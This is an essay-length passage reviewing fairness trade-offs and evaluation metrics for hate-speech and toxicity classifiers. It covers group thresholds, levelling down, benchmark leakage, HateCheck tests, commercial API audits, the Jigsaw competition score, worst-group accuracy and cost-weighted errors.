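Group-specific thresholds also require identifying the group a post targets when it arrives. A census record lists a person's race, but a post has no label for its target. Gupta and colleagues treat finding the target as a prediction task, in which one post can be about several groups and a detector makes more mistakes on some groups than on others.

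Detection errors weaken the correction. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the subgroup comments in the running example and wrongly assigns 2% of background comments to the subgroup, with errors unrelated to the toxicity score. Version C's higher threshold then applies to 400 of the 500 subgroup comments, and the subgroup's FPR falls only to 7.2%, not 4%. The threshold also applies to 190 background comments, so nearly a third of the comments it covers are not about the subgroup.

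Setting thresholds by author group is even harder, because dialect only weakly indicates race, so a threshold based on dialect would miss many of the people it was meant for.

### Adjusting one model after training

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, offer a way to change the trade-off after training without a group label for each new case. They keep two complete sets of weights, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for fairness, and train every mixture of them:

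θ = (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂.

For each batch, the method draws a random α, mixes the two sets, and adjusts both to reduce the cross-entropy loss plus α times a fairness loss. The fairest setting is α = 1, the reverse of Gupta and colleagues' scale. An extra term keeps the two sets from becoming alike. After training, the user picks an α and computes the mixture once.

On four tabular datasets and one of celebrity photographs, this single model's front was about as good as that of models trained separately for each setting. It needed twice the memory of one ordinary model and, on average, 36% more training time. On some datasets, at least one of its settings was both more accurate and fairer than the ordinary model.

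Han and colleagues did not test on text either, and their main fairness measure was demographic parity, which fits toxicity poorly because base rates differ between groups. The method would work with other fairness losses, and they tested two based on error rates.

### Levelling down

The gap between groups can also shrink through levelling down, where the better-served group does worse and the other does no better, as happened to calibration under Group DRO. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that levelling down is a normal result of how researchers define fairness.

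Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for black patients than for white ones. The developers first change the system's least certain "low risk" predictions for black patients to "high risk". More patients have unnecessary scans, but doctors catch more cancers. Eventually any further change would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap in recall remains. The developers can still close it by changing some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk". Doctors then miss more cancers in white patients, and no black patient is better off.

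Most fairness methods look for the most accurate classifier whose gap between groups is small enough, which can lead them to change predictions in both groups. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some. Changing a few in each group therefore loses less accuracy than closing the whole gap by changing more confident predictions in one group. Papers usually report only overall accuracy and the gap, so readers can't tell who gained and who lost.

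Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two popular toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In the cases they report, the method improved results for the worse-served group and worsened them for the better-served one. They concede that this doesn't show whether the better-served group's loss was necessary. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most methods lowered average recall for every group.

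Their objection has a long history in philosophy. If equality is all that matters, a society with no public housing is better than one that shares it out unequally. Philosophers who defend equality mainly reply either that it is one good among several, so a loss to everyone can outweigh it, or that the principle of equality, properly understood, already prefers outcomes in which everybody does better. Mittelstadt and colleagues think their objection withstands both replies, because a developer who relies on either one still has to show what good the levelling down did, which is seldom attempted in fairness papers.

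The argument is less clear-cut for moderation than for cancer screening. A missed cancer harms the patient, but flagging a comment can harm its author and protect the person it targets. Version E wrongly flags 1,416 more harmless background comments and spares no one in the subgroup, which is levelling down for authors. It also catches 104 more toxic background comments, which helps the people they attack. Moderators' time is also limited. If a site sends fewer background posts for review and uses the time to review posts about the subgroup, one group's loss does make the other's gain possible.

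### Did the smaller gap help anyone?

A gap in error rates can shrink from both ends, and simple arithmetic separates them. If *e* is a group's error rate before debiasing and *e′* its rate afterwards, then

gap closed = (*e* − *e′* for the worse-served group) + (*e′* − *e* for the better-served group).

The first term is the help and the second is the harm. Dividing the first by the total gives the share of the improvement that reached the people it was meant for. Gupta and colleagues' accuracies by group give these results:

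| Dataset and method | Gain for worse-served group (points) | Loss for better-served group (points) | Share of closure from gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GAP loss | 2.79 | 3.00 | 48% |
| Davidson, class-wise loss | 2.40 | 2.53 | 49% |
| Davidson, adversary | 0.05 | 3.47 | 1% |
| Civil Comments, GAP loss | 1.74 | 1.90 | 48% |
| Civil Comments, class-wise loss | 0.92 | 1.18 | 44% |
| Civil Comments, adversary | 0.42 | 2.24 | 16% |

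On the Davidson tweets, the adversary cut the gap by more than half but barely helped AAE speakers, since a gain of 0.05 points corresponds to less than one tweet in the test set.

The last step is to check whether the gain required the loss. A developer can do this by using the debiased model for the worse-served group and the original for everyone else. With a debiased model trained with the GAP loss on the Davidson tweets, accuracy would be 87.26% on AAE tweets and 90.35% on the others. Overall accuracy would rise from the original's 88.84% to about 89.6%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 5.9 points to 3.1. The dialect labels came from a program that uses only the text, so the developer could label new tweets the same way.

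The gain on AAE tweets therefore did not require the three-point drop on tweets in other dialects. That drop only closed the rest of the gap, which Mittelstadt and colleagues call levelling down. The same combination works on Civil Comments, except that the developer would need a rule for comments that mention both men and women.

Accuracy is a poor measure for this test because a gain can come from extra flags on a group whose labels are doubtful. Researchers should run the test separately on false positive and false negative rates, with confidence intervals for each group's change.

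### Two critics of the trade-off

Some researchers doubt that the trade-off matters much in practice. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied models that choose whom to help when education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety programmes have limited capacity. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, they report that adjusting the models' scores after training made the selections substantially fairer, with negligible loss of accuracy.

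The result makes sense for a list of fixed length, because a small correction swaps cases near the cut-off, where scores are almost equal. Suppose moderators can review only the 1,079 comments that the running classifier flags. Replacing 20 subgroup comments that are each 55% likely to be toxic with 20 background comments that are each 50% likely to be toxic loses one toxic comment on average, and precision falls from 60.7% to 60.6%. Version B in the table of five is another correction that loses little performance.

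The finding applies less well to a site that deletes posts automatically, or to a developer who insists on closing a large gap completely. Version C loses nine times as much F1 as version B to close the last 6 points of the gap. Results on toxicity data are also mixed. On Civil Comments, the drop from training with the GAP loss is negligible in accuracy but not in F1.

In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper, Abrams and Na (2021) argue that work on the trade-off rests on unexamined assumptions: that fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed, that mathematical equality can stand for fairness, that researchers can measure both without regard to history, and that collecting more data about marginalised people is a reasonable remedy. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite them for a related complaint, that papers rarely connect the fairness measures they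 propose to a theory of justice.

The first assumption is not generally true, since a classifier that uses context better can improve both scores. But a Pareto front doesn't depend on that assumption, because it only compares the classifiers a team has, and it shows that the adversary's loss is avoidable. The objection about history is harder to answer. Fronts for the Davidson tweets treat the raters' labels as the truth, so a model that doesn't flag AAE tweets the raters misread will seem to lie below the front, even though it may be the best one available.

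The fourth assumption is relevant to the standard advice to collect more data when a model is far from its best. For AAE, that would mean gathering more tweets by black users and asking AAE speakers to label them, including the abusive ones. Much of the burden of repairing the classifier would fall on the people it already treats worst.

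## Whether a high benchmark score shows that a classifier is good

Every Pareto front in the last section had F1, accuracy or AUC on one axis, on the assumption that a classifier with a higher score is better in at least that respect. Critics of benchmarks question that assumption. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community shares to compare methods. F1 on the Davidson tweets and AUC on Civil Comments are both benchmarks in this sense.

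### The critics' argument

Applied to hate speech, the case against relying on such scores runs as follows:

1. A benchmark score averages over the posts in a test set.
2. Posts by or about any one minority group are a small share of those posts.
3. A classifier can therefore treat one group very badly and keep nearly all of its score.
4. Harm to that group matters more than its share of the posts would suggest.
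5. So a high score does not show that a classifier is good.

Nobody seems to defend all five steps in this form, but three papers together make the main claims. Raji and colleagues doubt that scores are good evidence because of concerns about construct validity, which is how well a dataset and metric represent the task that researchers make claims about. They mostly criticise benchmarks for very general abilities, such as ImageNet for recognising objects in photographs and GLUE for understanding English. They are less critical of benchmarks for narrow practical tasks such as speech recognition, where one can ask whether the test resembles the job. Hate speech detection is closer to speech recognition, so the main question their criticism raises about it is whether the benchmark resembles the work the classifier will do.

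Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that a benchmark should favour an unbiased model over an otherwise equivalent biased one. They argue that many benchmarks don't, because a system can often raise its score with shortcuts that reproduce social biases. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, argue that errors against marginalised speakers matter morally, apart from their effect on performance.

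### How much harm an average can absorb

Accuracy is an average over posts, while AUC is an average over pairs of posts, with weights that depend on the make-up of the test set. F1 is calculated from counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, pooled across all posts. Macro F1 gives the rare toxic class as much weight as the harmless one, but it does not give a rare group any extra weight, because it still pools that group's posts with everyone else's.

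Serious harm to a group barely changes the score only when the group is small. If the example classifier flagged all 350 harmless comments about the subgroup instead of 70, F1 would drop from 0.697 to 0.607, which would alarm a developer.

Suppose that 50 of the 500 subgroup comments are about gay Muslims, and that 35 of these are harmless, of which the classifier flags 7. If it flagged all 35, nobody could post a harmless comment about gay Muslims on the site without it being flagged. Yet F1 would fall only to 0.687, accuracy from 94.3% to 94.0%, and AUC by at most 0.004. For comparison, the F1 of the unchanged BERT model on the Gab posts had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across training runs.

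A group can also be common in a dataset while its harmless posts are rare. In one version of the Davidson data, raters labeled only 302 of the 9,027 AAE tweets harmless. Flagging all 302 would lower a classifier's accuracy by little more than one percentage point, since the dataset has about 25,000 tweets. The critics' second step should therefore refer to a group's harmless posts if the concern is wrongful removal, and to its toxic posts if the concern is missed attacks.

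A high overall score can also hide errors that affect a group that isn't a minority. Wang and Song found an excess of missed attacks on women, which barely changed a model's overall score.

### Why errors against one group may count for more

Someone who counts every wrongly deleted post equally can accept all this arithmetic and still see no problem with the average. To them, the 28 extra comments that the classifier flagged in the example above count as 28 deletions, no matter who wrote them.

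One reply is that the errors repeatedly affect the same people. Suppose a person posts ten harmless comments about the subgroup, and the classifier wrongly flags each with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. The chance that the person loses at least one comment is 89%. For someone who posts ten harmless comments about other things, each with a 4% probability of being flagged, the chance is 34%. People who lose posts repeatedly may stop writing. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which the wrongful removal of disability-related content led creators to censor themselves and leave platforms.

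Blodgett and colleagues give a different reply, which would hold even if no posts were removed. They separate allocational harm, in which a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, from representational harm, in which it demeans a group or fails to recognise it. AAE speakers already face penalties for their dialect at school, when looking for housing and in court. A classifier that rates the dialect as offensive reproduces the old view that it is bad English. It also takes away places where people can use AAE freely, and it burdens speakers who change how they write to avoid removal.

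I find no step in this reasoning that would yield a number.

A developer who accepts that wrongly flagging AAE does more harm than its frequency suggests still can't work out how many points of F1 to give up for a given reduction in those errors. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to say which behaviours are harmful, to whom and why, but found that few do. Of the 146 papers on bias they surveyed, 32% had no apparent moral motivation, only concerns such as system performance. Thirty papers cited allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

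### When a high F1 measures something else

A high score can also mislead for reasons other than averaging. In 2019 the best published results for detecting hate speech on Twitter were F1 scores of 93% and 94%. Both came from models that used a dataset of about 15,000 tweets, which Waseem and Hovy had labelled as sexist, racist or neither. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) reproduced both results and found a mistake in each.

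In one study, a neural network first learned numerical representations of words from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets, so information about the test labels leaked into training. When Arango and colleagues learned the representations from the training tweets alone, macro F1 dropped from 93.1% to 73.1%.

The other study tripled the number of hateful tweets to balance the classes, then split the data into training and test sets, so copies of one tweet could land in both. Arango and colleagues put the chance of this at 38% for any hateful tweet, with 15% of the data held out for testing. The share of hateful tweets in the test set that have a copy in the training set is much higher, 1 − 0.15², or about 98%. A program that only looked for exact copies of hateful training tweets would therefore catch nearly all the hateful tweets in the test set. Copying the tweets after the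 split instead lowered macro F1 from 94.5% to 79.6%.

Two users had also written 65% of the hateful tweets in the dataset, and one of them had written nearly all the racist ones. Arango and colleagues estimated that a program recognising only those two accounts would have an F1 of 87%. The models' input did not include user names, but the models could still learn the two users' topics and writing styles. Arango and colleagues therefore split the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets. They also tested the models on tweets from a SemEval 2019 competition on hatred of women and immigrants.

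| Test | Macro F1, word-representation model | Macro F1, tripled-tweets model |
|---|---|---|
| As published, reproduced | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Mistake corrected | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| No author in both training and test sets | 43.9% | 34.9% |
| SemEval tweets | 47.5% | 47.2% |

The first two rows average over three classes, and the last two average over two classes, hateful and not hateful. Both models had an F1 of about 21% for the hateful class alone on the SemEval tweets.

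The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) also describes two models whose macro F1 fell by more than 30 points on other Twitter datasets, and *HateDay* found a similar drop on randomly sampled tweets. Better training data helps models generalise. Arango and colleagues capped the number of tweets per user and added hateful tweets from the Davidson dataset, which raised F1 on the hateful SemEval tweets to 53% and 62% with half as much training data. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) found in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* that combining datasets makes models more robust, even when the total amount of data is held constant.

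None of these experiments compared groups, so they don't directly support the claim that averages conceal harm to minorities. They support the critics' conclusion for a different reason, which is that the F1 of 93% mostly reflected leaked labels and two prolific authors. Computing F1 separately for each target group would not have revealed either problem.

### Tests aimed at particular faults

*HateCheck* uses 29 separate tests, each for one kind of hateful or harmless sentence, rather than a pooled score. Its researchers based the tests on a review of earlier work and interviews with people from civil society groups. The harmless sentences share words with hate speech. Some use slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, and some quote an insult to condemn it.

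Strong models did badly on some kinds of text. Wang and Song report that the fine-tuned BERT classifiers in the original study misclassified attacks on women about twice as often as attacks on other groups. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective had fewer faults than the research models but still struggled with reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and negated hate (for example, "no Muslim deserves to die").

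Wang and Song ran the tests again in September 2026 on four current language models. Besides overall performance, they measured how often a model changed its verdict on a hateful sentence when only the identity in it changed:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful sentences with a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% |
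| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% |

MiniMax had the lowest overall score but was the most consistent across groups. However, it wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it, sometimes after identifying the quotation in its explanation. It also reported a confidence of at least 0.9 on 84% of its errors, so a site that sent only low-confidence cases to human moderators would miss most of them.

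Reclaimed slurs remain a problem too. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, a category that *HateCheck* includes for only some groups. On sentences that all seven groups share, GLM's excess error rate for Black people was 3.6 points. The larger gap affects anyone who uses reclaimed slurs, but it comes mostly from how they write and much less from the mention of Black people.

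Bowman and Dahl raise two good objections to drawing conclusions from such tests. Any imperfect model would fail a benchmark made up entirely of its own mistakes, and when experts write the examples, the test leans towards faults that researchers already study. *HateCheck* can therefore show that a model has a weakness, but not how many real posts that weakness affects. A model that misclassifies every reclaimed slur may do little damage on a site where hardly anybody uses them, but a lot on one where most people do.

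The other objection is that a model can score lower just because the test uses a different definition of the task. All four of Wang and Song's models misclassified the same 26 sentences. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about three. Twenty-four of the 26, such as "You are human garbage," abuse an individual or an unprotected target. *HateCheck* counts them as harmless because they attack no protected group, but a site that bans all personal abuse would want them flagged.

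A test suite can also omit cases that matter. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the HateCheck tests to ten languages, including Arabic, but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent of the English examples. A model's score on it therefore doesn't show whether the model mistakes reclaimed slurs for hate speech.

### Unequal errors in services that people use

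Research models may perform better or worse than the products that moderate real sites. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services, and the figures below are their results on Civil Comments. The group figures are pinned AUCs, a measure its inventors later withdrew because it shifts with the share of a group's comments that are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each group.

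| Service | AUC, all comments | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 97.4% | 85% (LGBTQIA+) | 96% (disabled people) |
| Perspective | 97.2% | 86% (LGBTQIA+) | 98% (Latinx) |
| OpenAI | 86.9% | 72% (LGBTQIA+) | 87% (Latinx) |
| Microsoft | 81.7% | 58% (Black) | 73% (women) |
| Google | 67.4% | 45% (disabled people) | 73% (Latinx) |

The first column overstates how well the services perform, because the overall test used only comments on which all the raters agreed. Part of the drop from 97% to 86% may therefore come from harder comments. Harder comments do not explain the differences between groups, which are 11 or 12 points even for the two best services. A customer who chose between Amazon and Perspective by overall AUC would see two nearly perfect scores and learn nothing about the comments on which both do worst.

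On ToxiGen, the largely machine-written set, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. Its false positive rate on the whole dataset was 39%. These tests date from 2024, and the companies may have changed their models since.

Outsiders can audit these services because anyone can send them text, but they have no such access to the systems that large platforms run internally. York and McSherry (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, write in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that a statistic about mistakes by Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content became public through documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Evidence on languages other than English is also thinner. The few studies, including some on Hindi and Arabic, often find worse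 performance than in English, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

### What shared scores are good for

Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, and their history of the practice explains why. In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, began organising work on speech recognition and machine translation around a common task. Every competitor had the same public training data, and a referee scored their predictions on the same test. Researchers who had updated their results about twice a year could now check progress every hour. Face recognition had no common database until 1993, so before then nobody could make informed comparisons between the algorithms.

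Bowman and Dahl add that without a trusted shared measure, specialists can choose whichever test makes their own system look good. Arango and colleagues could find the two mistakes because both teams had followed common practice by using a public dataset, reporting F1 and releasing their code.

Standard scores also reflect missed attacks, which some fairness measures leave out. A missed attack lowers F1 but doesn't change the false positive rate, so a developer who looked only at the gap in false positive rates between groups could close it by letting through more attacks on the groups whose harmless posts the classifier flags too often.

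Small samples are another reason for caution about group scores. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand examples, and that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. A test set with a few hundred comments about a group is too small to detect either improvement. Wang and Song could distinguish gaps of a few points from zero with a purpose-built test that gave every group the same sentences, but this required artificial wording.

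### Whether an inaccurate classifier protects anyone

In *Separating Hate Speech and Offensive Language Classes via Adversarial Debiasing*, Yuan, Maronikolakis and Schütze (2022) argue that overall performance matters in practice because nobody will use a model with low accuracy, and because the targeted communities suffer more if too much hate speech goes undetected. A developer therefore needs a model that performs well overall and misses little hate speech.

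Their own figures complicate the argument. They trained a model on the Davidson tweets with the original class sizes, then on equal numbers of hateful, offensive and harmless tweets, and tested both versions on the same data:

| Training data | Accuracy | Share of hate speech found |
|---|---|---|
| Original class sizes | 91.2% | 22.0% |
| Equal class sizes | 75.2% | 81.8% |

The more accurate model missed more than three quarters of the hate speech. Yuan and colleagues prefer the less accurate one, which they consider more applicable in the real world, although labeling every tweet offensive would be about 77% accurate on this dataset.

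If 5.8% of the test tweets were hateful, as in the full dataset, the second model's accuracy on the rest must be about 75%, down from about 95% for the first. Out of 1,000 tweets, the second model would find 35 more hateful ones but misclassify about 195 more of the others. Some of these extra errors only confuse offensive tweets with harmless ones. Others label offensive tweets as hate speech, and many of these would probably affect AAE speakers, since most of the AAE tweets in this dataset are labeled offensive.

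The claim that nobody uses inaccurate models is also doubtful. Google sold a moderation service that wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless comments when Hartmann and colleagues tested it on Civil Comments. Buyers may not have known this, or may have had only the company's word to go on. Only the part of Yuan and colleagues' argument about the targets of hate speech holds up. A classifier that finds few attacks fails the people it should protect, even if its errors are spread evenly across groups.

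### Necessary, but not sufficient

A classifier needs a decent score on a sound test. A program that flags nothing satisfies equalised odds but protects nobody, and its F1 of zero is enough to reject it. Requiring a minimum score is not a reason to prefer the highest one, though. When raters have misread posts in African American English, always choosing the higher score can mean choosing the classifier that repeats their errors.

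A classifier that scores above that minimum may still block every harmless comment about gay Muslims, or may have merely learned the habits of two Twitter users. These problems need different evidence. Results for each group, with intervals, would reveal the first, while checks for leaked labels and tests on other datasets and unseen authors would reveal the second.

The critics' argument is also no reason to assume that a classifier with a lower F1 and a smaller gap is better. In the running example, raising the subgroup's threshold spared harmless comments but let through nearly as many toxic ones about the same group. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to leave up an attack than to delete a harmless comment, which neither F1 nor the size of the gap measures.

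## Proposals to replace or supplement the single score

F1 gives wrongly flagged posts and missed attacks fixed relative weights that nobody chose, and measures of the gap between groups leave out one of these two kinds of error. Some researchers have proposed scores whose weights are chosen by the designer of the formula, the site that uses the classifier, or the people who label the posts. Others would publish each group's results separately, without combining them.

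### The Jigsaw competition score

In 2019 Jigsaw ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, using the Civil Comments data. More than 3,000 teams entered, according to slides that the company presented at Data Council, a data conference. Kaggle ranked the entries by a single number:

score = ¼ AUC + ¼ *M*(Subgroup AUC) + ¼ *M*(BPSN AUC) + ¼ *M*(BNSP AUC).

*M* is a power mean over the *N* identities in the contest:

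*M*(*m*) = [(1/*N*) Σ *mᵢ*⁻⁵]^(−1/5).

The four equal weights and the exponent of −5 also appear in the grading script of mlebench, OpenAI's collection of Kaggle contests for testing AI agents. The script lists nine identities, including psychiatric or mental illness.

The negative exponent pulls the mean towards the lowest values. If a classifier has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for eight identities and 0.60 for the ninth, the ordinary average is 0.91 and the power mean is 0.83. Because the power mean has a weight of one quarter, near-random ranking for that one identity lowers the final score by about three points. Garg and colleagues say the attraction is that developers comparing debiasing methods have only one number to follow.

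Surana's comparison of reweighting and Group DRO with ordinary training allows a test of the formula. Four identities have complete results (white people, Christians, women and men), and Surana reports that Subgroup AUC did not change between methods. Applying the competition formula to those four gives:

| | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
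| Power mean of Subgroup AUC | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| Power mean of BPSN AUC | 0.850 | 0.927 | 0.893 |
| Power mean of BNSP AUC | 0.954 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| **Combined score** | **0.901** | **0.888** | **0.894** |

The model without any debiasing ranks first, as it does on plain AUC. Reweighting gained 0.077 on BPSN and lost 0.112 on BNSP, and the two metrics have equal weight. The exponent doesn't affect the ranking, which stays the same with an ordinary average or with the lowest value in each row of identities.

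The weights affect which model scores best. If BPSN had a weight of 0.32 and BNSP 0.18, with the other two left at 0.25, both debiased models would score slightly higher than the ordinary one. Equal weights treat ranking a harmless comment about a group too high as exactly as bad as ranking an attack on it too low. A site that mainly worries about silencing people could reasonably disagree, and would then pick a different model.

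The calculation leaves out black, Muslim, Jewish, and gay and lesbian people, because the test set had too few toxic comments about them to measure BNSP AUC. Three of these four groups had some of the lowest BPSN AUCs under ordinary training. Adding their BPSN results would raise reweighting's gain only from 0.077 to 0.080, so the order would change only if their BNSP losses were much smaller than the other groups'.

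*MAFIA* (2024) found a similar pattern when it compared versions of BERT on the competition score. Ordinary BERT scored 0.88. Three versions debiased for gender, race or religion scored 0.86 or 0.87, because their average BNSP AUC fell while their BPSN AUC stayed the same or fell slightly. The paper's method, which trains a small debiasing module for each kind of bias and learns to combine them, raised BNSP AUC from 0.92 to 0.95 and scored 0.89. Its BPSN AUC was 0.86, the same as ordinary BERT's. The best "fairness" result therefore came from catching more attacks, with no improvement for harmless comments about the groups.

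Three versions of the competition score are now in use. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, took the power mean of Subgroup AUC alone. That version does not change when a model scores all of a subgroup's comments too high, which is the most common fault. Their model learned to predict both whether a comment is toxic and which identities it mentions, and its training loss gave triple weight to harmless comments about identities. F1 rose to 0.71, from 0.66 for the best of the simpler networks, and BPSN AUC rose by 5 to 7% for the identities that most concerned them. Their version of the combined score rose by only 0.008.

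The script in mlebench also differs by rounding every prediction to 0 or 1 before computing the AUCs, which removes the ranking that AUC is meant to measure. An AUC computed from yes-or-no decisions is the average of recall and the share of harmless posts left up. For the running classifier, BPSN AUC becomes (0.80 + 0.80)/2 = 0.80, from the background's recall and the subgroup's true negative rate. To avoid lowering this version of the score, a higher subgroup threshold must spare about 2.5 harmless subgroup comments for each additional attack on the subgroup that the classifier misses, compared with 1.87 for F1. A score designed to expose bias can thus penalize a higher subgroup threshold more than F1 does.

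### Scoring by the worst-served group

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that test models on unfamiliar data, includes a version of Civil Comments. Its designers replaced the competition formula for simplicity, after talking to the dataset's creators. They also objected that Subgroup AUC can mislead because it assumes that a site could set a separate threshold for each group.

One proposed replacement is worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. The benchmark divides comments by eight identities and by label, which makes 16 groups, such as harmless comments about Muslims or toxic comments about women. Accuracy on toxic comments is recall, and accuracy on harmless ones is one minus the false positive rate (FPR). Because the two are measured separately, good recall cannot compensate for a high FPR.

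The benchmark's baseline results, from DistilBERT, make the case for looking beyond the average:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Toxic and harmless comments weighted equally | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO over the two labels | 90.2% | 69.1% |

The 13-point improvement came from methods that had no information about identities. The ordinary model was least accurate on toxic comments, catching only 57.4% of those about smaller religions, for instance, so any change that makes a model flag more comments raises its lowest group accuracy. Average accuracy fell because the model also flagged more harmless comments.

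Under Group DRO, the model wrongly flagged 27.8% of harmless comments about Black people, compared with 7.4% of those about Christians. Its lowest result was on toxic comments about Christians, of which it caught 69.2%. A developer could therefore have cut the FPR for comments about Black people from 28% to 7% without changing the worst-group score.

The running example behaves the same way. The table below uses the rounded version of the combined score.

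| Version of the running classifier | F1 | Combined score | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.697 | 0.867 | 80% |
| Slightly higher subgroup threshold | 0.696 | 0.854 | 76% |
| Much higher subgroup threshold | 0.679 | 0.809 | 54% |
| Better use of context | 0.708 | 0.880 | 80% |

Both alternative scores penalize the much higher threshold more than F1 does, because both give the subgroup's toxic comments a separate weight. Worst-group accuracy is 80% for both the original and the version that uses context. In the original, that figure is the share of harmless subgroup comments left up, while in the version that uses context, it is the share of toxic subgroup comments caught. The score therefore doesn't reflect the 56 additional harmless comments that the second version leaves up.

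The benchmark's designers acknowledge that it treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad and doesn't account for groups whose comments are harder to judge. It also leaves out people who belong to two groups. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added every pair of identities, which raised the number of groups from 16 to 72, and the worst-group accuracy of every method fell. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the lowest of 72 numbers can't be higher than the lowest of 16 among them. Noisy estimates for the smallest groups also lower the minimum.

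### Is the worst group the same group twice?

A minimum over noisy estimates causes more trouble when researchers use it to choose among many candidates. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) studied rewriting a language model's prompt automatically and reporting the best prompt's gain in worst-group performance. They measured each group's performance by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two labels. They found that the WILDS version of worst-group performance mostly tracks how often a model answers "toxic".

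On Civil Comments, Google's model Gemma 3 12B started at 66.5% on its worst group, comments about white people. The best of 36 alternative prompts raised the worst-group score by 1.9 points. To estimate the gain from chance alone, the researchers resampled the test comments 4,000 times, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that no prompt was truly better than the original, and recorded the largest remaining gain each time. These gains averaged 2.7 points, so the 1.9-point gain is not evidence of progress.

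The worst group stayed the same in fewer than half of the resamples, and four of the eight identities came last under at least one prompt. Each combination of identity and label had 200 comments, so the usual explanation for such instability, that the rarest identity has too few comments, does not apply.

The minimum score across groups can also hide a real gain. In a companion test covering six languages, one prompt raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, the worst language, by 6.1 points. German's score fell slightly, within the range of noise, and became the new minimum, so the reported worst-group gain was 2.4 points and not statistically significant. The gain in the minimum can never exceed the gain for the group that started worst. Reporting both gains requires no further predictions, because both are calculated from the same ones.

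Adding groups to a benchmark so that none is overlooked leaves fewer examples in each, and the test set must then be proportionately larger to detect the same change. Marchenko and Somov tested this on a different task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another. On the whole test set, 17 of 22 prompts gave a significant gain. When they divided the same examples at random into ten groups, none of the prompts did, although the predictions were identical.

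Their remaining gains also did not carry over to other models. They took the four prompts that had significantly helped the worst group on Gemma and ran them unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None helped, and two made the same group significantly worse on at least one of the models. Four prompts on two tasks are too few to support a general rule, but the result is reason enough to test a prompt on a second model before claiming that it protects a group.

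### Putting a price on each error

Developers can also state how bad each kind of error is and add up the damage:

cost = *c*(FP) × false positives + *c*(FN) × false negatives.

The weights given to false positives and false negatives, *c*(FP) and *c*(FN), affect the ranking of classifiers only through their ratio, *r* = *c*(FP)/*c*(FN). When *r* = 1, wrongly flagging a harmless comment counts as much as missing an attack.

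In the running example, raising the subgroup threshold slightly flags 35 fewer harmless comments but misses 21 more toxic ones, so it beats the original classifier if *r*, the harm of a false alarm relative to a miss, is above 0.6. Raising the threshold much further flags another 21 fewer harmless comments but misses another 33 toxic ones, which is an improvement only if *r* is above 1.57. F1 implicitly uses an *r* of about 0.53 here, so it narrowly favors the original. A site that sends flags to a moderator might set *r* at 0.2, since checking a false alarm takes a few seconds, while a site that deletes comments and bans their authors might set it at 3.

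The version that uses context beats the original at any *r* above 0.27, so a developer can prefer it without settling on an exact value of *r*. When the ranking of two classifiers changes at some *r*, a paper can report that value and let readers apply their own. This is a better response than keeping F1 to the objection that weights hide a value judgement, because F1 has hidden weights too.

The weight on each type of error can also vary by group. If a site thinks flagging a harmless subgroup comment is twice as bad as flagging a harmless background comment, it doubles *c*(FP) for the subgroup. Nobody has a principled way to choose that factor, however, and the people affected by the errors seldom get to set it.

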